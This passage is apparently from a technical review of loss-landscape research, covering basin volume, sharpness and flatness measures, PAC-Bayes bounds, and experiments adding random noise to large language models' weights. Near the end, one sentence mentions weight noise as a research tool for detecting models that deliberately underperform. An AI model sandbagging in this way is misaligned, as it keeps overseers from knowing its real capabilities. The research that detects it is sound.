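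Some theories of grokking suggest the opposite. *How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes that the weights move randomly among solutions with zero training loss, leaving narrow ravines for a wide valley where solutions generalise. If that were right, the measured basin should grow, unless the valley curves so much that measurements along straight lines miss most of it.

*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes another theory, which treats grokking as slow relaxation towards the state of greatest entropy, as in glass. Entropy here is the logarithm of the total volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. The theory is compatible with a shrinking basin if the solutions that generalise have small basins but are numerous.

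Even networks that have grokked may not be typical of the available volume. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) took networks trained on modular arithmetic using the optimiser AdamW and compared them with networks sampled by volume. After both had memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task and the trained ones about 75%. So, contrary to the strong version, the optimiser may produce a more fragile network than a random draw would, even when the two generalise equally well.

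The basin can shrink even while the estimated local learning coefficient, λ, falls during grokking, as Cullen and colleagues found. A lower λ means that the solution is more degenerate, but the basin's volume, V(ε) ≈ cε^λ, also depends on the constant c. Suppose a memorising solution has λ = 60 and c = 1, and a generalising one has λ = 40 and c = 10⁻⁶⁰. At a cutoff of ε = 0.01, their volumes are 10⁻¹²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁴⁰, so the generalising solution has the smaller basin. At ε = 0.0001, they are 10⁻²⁴⁰ and 10⁻²²⁰, so it has the larger one.

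This may not resolve the whole conflict. Cullen and colleagues found that total curvature also fell as test accuracy rose. In a quadratic bowl, the typical distance to the cutoff is inversely proportional to the square root of the total curvature, so the radius method should have measured their basins as larger rather than smaller. The networks in the two studies differed in activation function, training data and task size, and Fan and colleagues measured distances relative to the size of the weights. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Measuring λ, total curvature and basin volume in the same training runs would show whether the disagreement is real.

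## Does resistance to weight noise predict generalisation?

Researchers can move the weights a fixed distance and measure how much the loss rises, instead of measuring how far the weights can move before the loss crosses a threshold. The rise in loss is the solution's sharpness. In early experiments on small image classifiers, networks with lower sharpness usually did better on test data. In later experiments this correlation often disappears or reverses, even with measures that don't depend on the scale of the weights, so low sharpness alone is not a reliable sign that a network will generalise.

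### Average-case and worst-case sharpness

Average-case sharpness is the expected rise in training loss L when one adds Gaussian noise δ of width σ to every weight:

S_avg = average of L(w + δ) − L(w).

Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise that any change of length ρ or less can cause:

S_max = maximum of L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

For small weight changes at a minimum, S_avg is σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and S_max is ρ²/2 times the largest curvature. Suppose a network has a million weights, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.001 in all the others. The worst change of a given length raises the loss about 91,000 times as much as random noise of the same typical length.

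Worst-case and average-case sharpness also behave differently in a network that is still training. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that worst-case sharpness then depends mainly on the slope of the loss, because the worst small change to the weights is a step straight uphill. The slope does not affect average-case sharpness, because steps uphill and downhill cancel.

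### The early evidence

In 2017, Nitish Keskar and others linked sharpness to batch size. SGD usually estimates the slope from 32 to 512 examples at a time, and networks trained with much larger batches did worse on test data. Large batches led to sharp minima and small batches to flat ones, as Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) recount in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*. Keskar's group suggested that the noisier slope estimates from small batches help the weights escape sharp basins.

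In 2020, Yiding Jiang and others made a much broader comparison. They trained a large set of image classifiers with different settings and tested more than 40 measures that might predict the classifiers' test performance. The sharpness measures did best, according to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021). Dziugaite and others objected that averaging a measure's scores across settings could hide failures. A measure that ranks networks correctly in nine settings and backwards in a tenth can still have a high average score, but it would be unreliable in a new setting.

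Foret and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights.

1. Compute the slope of the loss on a batch of examples.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ straight uphill.
3. Compute the slope again at this new point.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary training step using the second slope.

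SAM often improves test accuracy. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Test accuracy was 79.3% with ordinary SGD and 81.2% with SAM at radius ρ = 0.2, but only 72.3% at ρ = 0.8. The gain at the smaller radius doesn't prove that flatness caused it, because SAM changes every training step and may help in some other way.

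### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that sharpness can change while the network's function stays the same. For example, a two-weight network with loss (vw − 1)² has a minimum wherever vw = 1, and the curvature across the valley there is 2(v² + w²). This curvature is 4 at v = w = 1 and about 200 at v = 0.1 and w = 10. Noise of width 0.1 in the weights raises the average loss by 0.02 at the first point and by 1.0 at the second. Both settings give the same output for every input, so they have the same test error.

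ReLU networks allow the same rescaling between layers. Dinh and colleagues showed that this rescaling can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large, unless the Hessian there is zero. They also showed that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the connected low-loss region around any minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero has infinite volume. The region's total volume therefore can't distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

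The local learning coefficient avoids the problem, because rescaling doesn't change it. In the two-weight example it is ½ at both points.

This objection describes a way sharpness could behave that may not occur in networks people actually train. SGD tends to bring the two weights in the earlier example closer to equal size, so it is unlikely to stop at w = 10 and v = 0.1. The early correlations could therefore be real. Even so, sharpness can't by itself explain generalisation, because it can change while the function stays the same.

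### What invariance fixes, and what it does not

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and others introduced in 2021, removes the effect of rescaling by making the noise on each weight proportional to its size. With noise of 10%, the average loss in the two-weight example rises by 0.0201 at both points. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that the same correction works for modern image classifiers, including transformers, although for some layers it is only approximate.

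Invariance removes one source of error, but an invariant measure doesn't necessarily predict generalisation. For example, a measure that gives every network the value 1 is invariant, but it can't predict which networks will generalise better.

Most invariant measures also still depend on how confident a classifier is. Relative flatness, which Henning Petzka and others proposed in 2021, combines the curvature of a single layer, usually the last, with the size of that layer's weights. Despite its name, lower values mean a flatter solution. For one example it equals

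‖h‖² × Σ pₖ‖wₖ − w̄‖²,

where h is the input to the last layer, pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, wₖ is the row of weights for that class, and w̄ is the average of the rows, weighted by their probabilities. If the network is certain of one class, this is zero.

A two-class network with an h of length 1 and last-layer weight rows of 1 and −1 gives its preferred class a probability of 0.88 and has a relative flatness of 0.42. Multiplying the last layer's weights by five raises the probability to 0.99995 and lowers relative flatness to 0.0045, but it changes none of the predicted labels, so test accuracy stays the same. Training with the usual classification loss tends to keep increasing confidence in this way long after the network classifies every training example correctly. Andriushchenko and colleagues report the same problem for adaptive sharpness, and also measure adaptive sharpness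 after fixing the scale of the outputs.

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, measure how unevenly a layer's curvature is spread over its directions, rather than the total amount, and report a strong correlation with generalisation. Multiplying all the curvatures by 100 makes the same noise raise the loss 100 times as much but leaves their measure unchanged, so if the measure does predict generalisation, it isn't because the network resists noise.

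### The PAC-Bayes argument

PAC-Bayes theory gives the most rigorous reason to expect noise resistance to help generalisation. It compares two distributions over the weights, a prior and a "posterior". The prior, which one must choose before seeing the training data, is often a Gaussian centred on some starting point w₀. The posterior can be the trained weights w plus Gaussian noise, and need not come from Bayesian inference. If both Gaussians have standard deviation σ, the KL divergence between them is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²).

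A standard form of the bound applies to error rates. For n training examples, with probability at least 1 − q,

test error under noise ≤ training error under noise + √((‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2√n/q)) / (2n)).

More noise usually raises the first term on the right, but it always lowers the second, which is the penalty for moving away from the prior. Suppose the trained weights are a distance of 10 from w₀, with 50,000 examples and q = 0.05. The penalty is 1.12 for noise of width 0.02, which makes the bound useless. It falls to 0.22 for a width of 0.1 and to 0.075 for 0.3. The bound is therefore useful for a network that still fits its training data under noise of width 0.3. This is close to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument that imprecise weights take fewer bits to describe.

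A small bound guarantees that a network does well on new data, at least with noise added to its weights, but a network with a large bound may do just as well. Rescaling the weights can also change the bound without changing the function. If w₀ is zero, the setting w = 10 and v = 0.1 has a higher loss under noise and a larger penalty than v = w = 1. The bound holds for both settings but is looser for the first.

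### A bound for transformers

PAC-Bayes bounds usually require the trained weights, so they can't be used before training to predict which tasks a network will learn well. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, avoid this by building a transformer by hand. Its inputs are strings of bits, and its target is a weighted sum of parity terms, each of which depends on whether a chosen group of bits contains an even number of ones. They prove that the network's total curvature is at most of order ωD³, where ω is the number of terms and D is the number of bits in each.

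They then assume that training finds a solution with zero training loss that is no sharper than the hand-built one, on average under noise, and has no larger weights. The bound applies to any such solution, even if it works quite differently from the hand-built one. In their tests, trained transformers had total curvature and weight norms about 100 times lower than the hand-built versions, so the assumption is plausible for these tasks. The gap between training and test loss also grew with both ω and D, as the bound predicts.

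For 20-bit inputs and ten terms of two bits each, the bound becomes informative with 8,192 examples, less than 1% of the possible inputs. But this version of the bound relies on measurements of how noise changes the curvature of the hand-built network. The version that relies only on proofs needs about 2 billion examples, far more than the roughly one million possible inputs.

The same method suggests why writing out intermediate steps helps a transformer compute the parity of a long string. If the transformer writes the running parity after each bit, every step combines only two bits and the bound on the error grows linearly with the string's length, whereas the bound grows exponentially if it has to answer without these steps. Upper bounds can't prove that the second task is harder, but the difference in the bounds fits what others have observed in training.

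Lintilhac and Shaikh's work shows how flatness could lead to generalisation in a transformer. It doesn't explain why training would find a flat solution, and it covers only small transformers on artificial tasks.

### Sharper networks that do better

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts accuracy in larger networks, including 56 image transformers of the same design trained on ImageNet with different settings. They compared every pair of networks and counted how often the sharper one had the higher test error. The rank correlation was close to zero or negative. They also studied networks fine-tuned from pretrained image and language models.

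Overall, sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with test error. A higher learning rate lowers test error in some setups and raises it in others, so the correlation between sharpness and error can change sign. In several cases, sharper networks did consistently better on images that differed from the training data. These 2023 results suggest that the earlier correlations were specific to the networks and settings that researchers had compared.

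Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) ran a more tightly controlled experiment in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. Within each group of networks they trained, the initial weights and the order of the training data were the same, and only the regularisation (the measures taken against overfitting) differed. One of these measures was augmentation, which randomly rotates and crops the training images. The table gives averages over ten groups for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

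| Training | Test accuracy | Relative flatness (lower is flatter) |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The ranking by accuracy is the exact reverse of the ranking by flatness. The sharpest network also did better on blurred and otherwise corrupted images, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Even SAM, which Foret and colleagues designed to find flat minima, made the network sharper by this measure when added to any of the other methods.

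The pattern has exceptions. SAM with a very small radius of 0.0025 made the CIFAR-10 network flatter and slightly more accurate. At a radius of 0.25, relative flatness was 4,876 and accuracy was 83.5%. At 0.5, accuracy fell to 62.9%, while relative flatness stayed above 4,000. On another image dataset, SAM alone improved accuracy without increasing sharpness.

Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret sharpness as a sign of how complex the learned function is. In one test, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. A network may therefore be sharp because the task requires a precise boundary rather than because it has memorised its data. This interpretation also fits the finding that networks trained on more data have smaller basins, since augmentation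 works much like extra data.

However, the networks' confidence may explain much of the difference in the table. The unregularised network fitted every training image with a training loss of about 0.0001, so it gave its answers probabilities close to 1. This makes relative flatness very low. The most accurate network classified only about 97.7% of the training images correctly, judging by its test accuracy and the reported gap.

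Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Networks trained on completely random labels fitted those labels perfectly and had a relative flatness of 47, which makes them about 100 times flatter by this measure than the best network in the study. Relative flatness is therefore a poor way to compare networks that fit their training data with different degrees of confidence, whether the correlation is positive or negative.

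### Is flatness necessary?

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion using the same measure, relative flatness. They first tracked it during grokking, in a two-layer transformer that learned modular arithmetic. Relative flatness stayed high while the network was memorising and fell sharply around the time the network began to generalise.

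They then added a term to the loss that rewards sharpness. On CIFAR-10, this held test accuracy at around 60%, compared with a best of about 78%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the figures were about 38% and 43%. When they removed the term partway through training and applied standard regularisation, accuracy recovered. On CIFAR-10, relative flatness fell from 2,210 to 1.9 over the same period.

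For comparison, they also discouraged neural collapse, the tendency of a network to represent all images of a class in nearly the same way. This did not affect accuracy, which shows that interfering with the network's internal geometry does not always harm it.

The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, since the researchers changed the flatness themselves. But calling flatness "necessary" seems too strong when the network still reaches 60% accuracy on ten classes without it. The added term also works against the ordinary loss. As Han and colleagues acknowledge, it has an effect only while the network is uncertain, whereas the ordinary loss rewards confidence. Forcing a network to stay uncertain could harm its accuracy even if sharpness does no damage. Han and colleagues also report that encouraging flatness doesn't improve accuracy much, so flatness may be more useful for diagnosis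 than as a goal of training.

A further problem is that Han and colleagues, to save computation, trained on an upper bound on relative flatness rather than relative flatness itself. For one example, the bound is ‖h‖² times the sum of the squared last-layer weights, times 1 − Σpₖ². Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that this bound can change when the predictions don't. Adding the same numbers to every class's row of weights shifts all the outputs equally, which leaves the probabilities and the exact relative flatness unchanged. Suppose the last layer has a single input of 1 and three classes with weights 2, 1 and 0. The squared weights add up to 5. Adding 10 to each weight raises that sum to 365, so the bound becomes 73 times as large.

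This flaw can affect training. Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions, in which the substitute was 100 times as large for one network as for the other. After a single training step that included the substitute, the two networks in every pair made different predictions. Their predictions still matched when Opazo first subtracted the average row from the weights. In ordinary trained networks, the excess was only about 10 to 12% at first and shrank during training, so this flaw alone probably doesn't explain Han and colleagues' results.

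Opazo also repeated the longer CIFAR-10 experiment. The added term lowered accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy rose by 11.9 points after its removal. The effect is therefore real, but it didn't reliably resemble grokking. In three of five runs the network memorised the training data but didn't fall far enough behind on test data, and in the other two it fell behind but didn't memorise. The results for modular arithmetic were even less clear. In a separate test, Opazo kept the substitute about 100 times as large throughout training without changing the network's function, and grokking began at exactly the same step. Whether exact relative flatness is necessary for generalisation is still unresolved.

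### Training with weight noise

Some engineers want noise resistance for its own sake. Analog chips, which may use less energy than digital ones, store weights as physical quantities that are never exact. Jacobson and colleagues studied how to train networks for such hardware, either with SAM or by adding random noise to the weights at each training step. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter, so that making all the weights larger wouldn't reduce the noise's effect. The table gives some of their test accuracies on CIFAR-100.

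| Training | No test noise | Test noise 0.03 | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 79.3% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| Noise of 0.05 | 78.7% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| Noise of 0.08 | 77.1% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 81.2% | 75.3% | 64.4% | 53.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.8 | 72.3% | 67.0% | 50.9% | 19.0% |

Training with noise of 0.08 made the network far more resistant to strong noise than ordinary training did, but it lowered accuracy without noise by 2.2 points. SAM with a small radius improved both resistance and accuracy without noise. Whether greater resistance comes with higher accuracy therefore depends on the training method.

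The table also shows that the best training noise can be stronger than the test noise. For test noise of 0.07, training with 0.08 gave 61.4%, compared with 59.4% for training with 0.07. Jacobson and colleagues explain this with a PAC-Bayes bound in which stronger training noise raises the training loss but reduces the penalty for distance from the prior. Under this bound, stronger noise can be better, but the bound does not specify how much stronger it should be.

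Low training loss under noise didn't ensure good test performance under the same noise either. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of images, the network trained with noise of 0.08 had the highest training loss but generalised best at every noise strength. Noise resistance, like accuracy, may not carry over from the training examples to new ones, so a network that looks flatter on the training set can be less robust on new images.

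Accuracy and noise resistance can also move in opposite directions within a single training run. During ordinary training on CIFAR-100, test accuracy without noise kept rising until training converged, while accuracy under weight noise of 0.05 peaked earlier and then declined. Training with strong enough weight noise removed the decline, but SAM only delayed it.

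## What happens when random noise is added to a large language model's weights?

Researchers can usually add some random noise to a large language model's weights before its benchmark scores change, and some noisy copies score higher than the original. Both results depend on how researchers score the model. The loss rises smoothly even where the benchmark scores stay flat, and much of the improvement comes from selecting the best of thousands of noisy copies and combining their answers by vote.

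### How far the noise moves a model

Gaussian noise of width σ moves a model with d weights a distance of about σ√d, because the squared change in each weight averages σ². With σ = 0.001 and 7 billion weights, this distance is about 84. Its standard deviation is only about 0.0007, so the noisy copies all lie in a thin shell around the original.

The effect of a given σ depends on the size of the weights. If the weights in a layer are typically around 0.02, noise of 0.001 changes them by about 5%. If they are typically around 0.002, the same noise changes them by about 50%. Weight sizes vary between models and layers and change during training, so the same σ can be mild in one case and severe in another.

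*Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports tests on nine public language models, with noise added to both the weights and the inputs of the layers. It measures noise on a relative scale and gives the level at which a model picks the correct next word half as often as it does without noise. For GPT-2 large, an older model with 36 layers, this level was about 26%. The two smallest models in the Pythia family were more sensitive. Even at 0.2% noise, the effect on them was not proportional to the strength of the noise.

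### A plateau, then a collapse

In their study of basins in language models, Chen and colleagues used the same σ for every weight. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with 8 billion weights. Four benchmarks measured general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and whether the model declines harmful requests. They scored each answer as right or wrong. For each model, they picked a random direction and moved the weights along it step by step.

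The table gives the programming scores of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Noise σ | Distance moved | Programming score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 84 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 167 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 251 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 335 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 418 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 502 | 0 |

As more random noise is added to a large language model's weights, its score on a task hardly changes at first, then drops to zero. In one model, the general knowledge score stayed at 0.76 and the mathematics score at 0.84 up to noise of 0.0015. The plateau, the range of noise over which the score hardly changes, was narrower for programming than for general knowledge in both Qwen and Llama. In Mistral, safety had the narrow plateau.

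Larger models had wider plateaus. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the one with 0.5 billion weights had hardly any plateau, while the 32-billion model tolerated nearly twice as much noise as the 7-billion one. Measured as distance, the 32-billion model's plateau was more than four times as wide, because distance also grows with the number of weights.

When researchers compare models of different sizes using noise of the same total length, wider networks can look flatter than they are. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) explains that the noise is spread over more weights, so each weight changes less. This doesn't explain the result for the Qwen models, because Chen and colleagues fixed σ and let the total length grow. But they didn't scale σ to the size of the weights, so a model with larger weights would also have looked more robust.

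The same problem affects comparisons over training. Chen and colleagues found that the plateau widened as they trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose, however, found that local volume shrank during training. Growing weights could contribute to both results, because they make a fixed amount of noise weaker relative to the weights but also reduce local volume.

### Do most directions behave alike?

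A single random direction is weak evidence about a space with 7 billion dimensions, so Chen and colleagues also ran a statistical test. It treats each random direction as a coin toss: the score either stays exactly the same or changes. If 100 random directions in a row left the score unchanged, we could say with 99% confidence that at least 95% of all random directions leave it unchanged.

Researchers concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of noise directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's score on the safety benchmark unchanged at σ = 0.01. At σ = 0.02, the figure was over 65%.

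These noise levels are hard to reconcile with their other results. The same model's programming score had already reached zero at 0.006, and they describe its safety plateau as about as wide as its general knowledge plateau. They also describe the test as using noise only up to 0.003. Most random directions plausibly behave alike, but the value of 0.01 may not be on the same scale as the table above.

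### The plateau depends on the score

The plateaus appeared mainly when answers were scored as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used a benchmark based on the probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B assigns, the landscape was smooth. They think this explains why Peng and others, who used a probability-based score in 2024, saw a gradual decline instead of a plateau.

A smooth change in probabilities can produce both a plateau and a collapse. Suppose a model has to write 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and always picks the most probable token. At each step it gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and one wrong token 0.1. If noise lowers 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the model still writes the right token. The text changes only when the wrong token becomes more probable, which requires the logarithm of the right token's odds to fall by 2.2. The table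 shows the results when noise shifts this logarithm by an independent Gaussian amount at each step.

| Typical shift | Chance that one token changes | Chance that all 100 stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000006 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.014 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.14 | below one in a million |

The text almost certainly stays the same at a noise level of 0.5 but probably changes at 1. This transition is sharper for long answers because there are more places where the noise can change the text.

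The loss of the small GPT-2 model has no such flat floor. It was 3.05 without noise, 3.07 at σ = 0.005, 3.13 at 0.01, 3.68 at 0.02 and 7.41 at 0.035. Doubling the noise from 0.005 to 0.01 quadrupled the rise in loss, as it would if the rise were quadratic in σ. Beyond 0.01, the loss rose faster than quadratically.

Chen and colleagues argue that the plateau is more than a threshold effect, because the noisy models on it often phrased their solutions differently but still reached the right answer. This is a fair point, since an answer can survive changes to individual tokens. But the different phrasing also means that a noisy model on the plateau no longer computes the same function as the original. A measurement based on KL divergence, like the one behind local volume, would detect this difference at much lower noise levels than the benchmark would.

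### Random directions and the worst direction

Chen and colleagues also searched for the most harmful direction, using gradient steps to find a change that raises the loss as much as possible, then scaling it to the same length as the random noise. All three models lost all four abilities at the smallest step plotted. This is compatible with a wide plateau, because random noise moves the weights very little along any single direction. At σ = 0.001, it moves a model with 7 billion weights a total distance of 84, but typically only 0.001 along a direction chosen in advance.

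Fine-tuning (further training on a new dataset) falls between these extremes. One pass through a set of instructions and answers moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights a distance of at most about 3, while random noise of 0.003 moved them 251. Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning stays on the plateau. They also propose that the damage from random noise is an upper limit on the damage from harmless fine-tuning, since fine-tuning is meant to improve the model.

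Their own measurements on the small GPT-2 model count against this upper limit if we compare weight changes of equal length. Fine-tuning on a different collection of web text moved the weights only as far as random noise of 0.00005 would, but it raised the loss on the original text from 3.05 to 3.51. Random noise a hundred times stronger raised the loss only to 3.07. Training moves the weights in directions that affect the output, so even a short step can matter.

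Tolerance of random noise may still be useful in practice. The small model forgot less during later fine-tuning when it had been trained with noise of 0.01 added to its weights at each step. At the largest distance tested on a mathematics dataset, its loss on the original text was 4.57, compared with 7.64 for the model trained without noise. Its loss before fine-tuning was slightly higher, at 3.11 instead of 3.05.

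### Noisy copies that score higher

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, studied noisy copies of a model that outperform the original. They defined solution density as the probability that random noise raises a model's score on a task by at least a margin m. At a noise scale of σ = 0.001, this density rose steadily with model size across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, for several values of m.

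With a margin of zero, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, it rose from 8% to 60%.

These percentages are less surprising than they look, because if a task's loss slopes at all at the trained weights, half of all very small random changes lower it. Noise too weak to do harm should therefore give a share of about 50%, and ties raise that share. At this margin, the trend may mostly mean that the same noise damages larger models less, as Chen and colleagues found. Densities at higher margins are better evidence that noise can improve a model.

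Gan and Isola also asked whether the better copies are good at everything or only at particular tasks. They ranked 500 noisy copies on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry. They measured specialisation as 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings, which is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. This measure rose with model size, which they interpret as a sign that the copies are specialists.

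This measure can't distinguish specialists from copies that scored well by luck. If all the copies were equally good and differed only in which test questions they happened to get right, the rankings would also be unrelated and the measure would be close to 1. To show that a copy is a specialist, researchers need to retest it on new questions from the same task.

A toy experiment by Gan and Isola helps explain how specialists could arise. They trained a small network to continue curves, then added noise to its weights and tested how well 1,000 noisy copies continued a straight line. Around an untrained network, they found no good copies. Noise could not improve a network trained only on straight lines, because it was already nearly perfect. Noise helped when the training data mixed straight lines with waves and other shapes. The original network could then continue a curve as any of several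 shapes, and some copies were more likely to produce straight lines.

### Guess, select and vote

Gan and Isola turned their observation into a method called RandOpt, which replaces the training that usually follows pretraining.

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, each with its own random noise, with σ set to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Test each copy on the same 200 training questions.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
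4. Give each new question to all 50 and return the most common answer.

They tested it on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. With the same amount of training computation, it mostly matched or beat the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO, as well as evolution strategies, which improve the weights through repeated rounds of noise. It achieved almost nothing on untrained models and didn't help the smallest GPT-2.

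The main comparison gave RandOpt 50 answers per question, while PPO and GRPO had only one. Voting over 50 answers also helped the other methods, and lifted all of them to about 79% on Countdown with a 7-billion-weight OLMo model. Without voting, RandOpt was much weaker. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 50 copies together scored 76.4%, the best single copy 67.9% and the original 58.8%. Fine-tuning the original on answers from the 50 copies gave a single model that scored 74.9%, so gradient descent can put most of the gain into one set of weights.

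About three fifths of Qwen2.5-3B's improvement on GSM8K came from formatting. The benchmark's strict checker rejects a correct number if the model doesn't put it after a particular marker. Gan and Isola sorted the improved answers and found that, of the final 86.7% accuracy, 19.0 percentage points came from answers that were already right but badly formatted, and 12.3 points came from problems the original model had got wrong. Another 0.7% of questions went from right to wrong.

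These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict checker. In another of their comparisons, the same model starts at 79.8% and RandOpt raises it to 87.1%, a gain of only about 7 points. How much noise seems to improve a model can therefore depend heavily on how the benchmark scores its answers. Gan and Isola note that researchers have also studied weight noise as a way to detect models that deliberately underperform.

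### The same gains without touching the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reran the released code and reproduced the gains. The 7-billion-weight OLMo model improved by 25.2 points on Countdown and 19.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems, both larger gains than originally reported. They then asked whether the noise needs to be in the weights.

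The Countdown gain doesn't seem to require noise in all the weights. Noise in a single block of layers recovered much of the gain, and noise in a single component of the first block recovered at least 85% of it. The researchers then left the weights unchanged and added noise to the model's output scores, the numbers it converts into token probabilities. Each "copy" was the same model with its own fixed random bias for or against every token in the vocabulary. One copy might slightly favour "so" over "therefore" on every question. Selection and voting worked as before.

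The table compares the methods on the OLMo model. The method in the last column draws 50 answers from the original model, picking tokens at random according to their adjusted probabilities, then takes a vote. It adds no noise to the weights and involves no selection.

| Task | Original | Noise in all weights | Random output bias | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
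| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH-500 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.0% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 38.2% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 62.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% |

Across four models and seven tasks, weight noise and output bias were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 comparisons. Each performed better in three of the other six.

Voting can improve accuracy even if no copy is better than the original. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a hard question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A single attempt usually fails, but among 50 attempts the right answer gets about 20 votes and each wrong one about five, so the vote is almost always correct.

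Selection matters more for weaker models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 24.9% with sampling and voting, to 33.2% with weight noise and to 40.4% with output bias. But selection can reward a shortcut. In a chemistry task that asks for a reaction's type, both kinds of noise raised this model's accuracy from 6.3% to 31.9%, which is exactly the score for always naming the most common type.

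Dufour and colleagues propose that the two kinds of noise act alike because a small change to the weights shifts the output scores roughly in proportion to the size of the change. At σ = 0.001, this linear approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which noise changed the OLMo model's preferred next token. At σ = 0.006, it predicted only 25.3%.

### Are the selected copies really better?

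Retesting suggests that most of the selected copies scored well by luck. Dufour and colleagues found that the best single OLMo copy beat the original by 11 points on the 200 Countdown questions used for selection, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. On 200 new questions, selected copies averaged 69.7%, random copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%.

Chance alone could produce a gap of this size. If 5,000 copies were equally good and their scores on 200 questions varied with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 11 points above the average.

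Dufour and colleagues also report that the 50 selected directions were no more similar to one another than random directions, and take this as evidence against a dense region of experts. This test is too weak to support much. If all 50 copies had moved three times as far as usual along one shared, useful direction, the cosine similarity between them would rise by only about one billionth in a model with 7 billion weights, far below the random variation in the measurements.

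In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) independently ran RandOpt on smaller Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the test accuracy of the best of 1,000 copies, averaged over five runs.

| Task and model | Original | Best single copy | Vote of the best 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 12.2% | 14.6% | 36.0% |
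| Countdown, 3B | 15.5% | 18.9% | 50.1% |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 43.8% | 44.0% | 47.1% |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 61.5% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 41.0% | 39.8% | 53.6% |

The best single copy was usually only slightly better than the original. On MATH-500 it was worse, even though its score on the selection questions had risen from 58.0% to 63.3%. Voting again produced most of the gain.

Another experiment used a guided search, which chose the next changes to test based on earlier scores, within a random subspace of 64 directions. One of ten runs on the 3-billion-weight model found a single copy that scored 34.5% on new Countdown questions, more than twice the original's 15.5%. Later runs didn't find that region again, even in the same subspace. Much better weights can therefore exist near the original, but they seem to be rare in these smaller models.

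There could still be a dense region of experts around larger models. Dufour and colleagues tested models only up to 7 billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola measured the highest solution densities at 32 billion. Running the retest at that size would be the most useful next experiment.

### An explanation from hidden states

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) suggest why adding random noise to a model's weights could produce real experts. They think a pretrained model already has the ability to do many tasks, and that a constant shift in its activations is enough to bring out one of these abilities.

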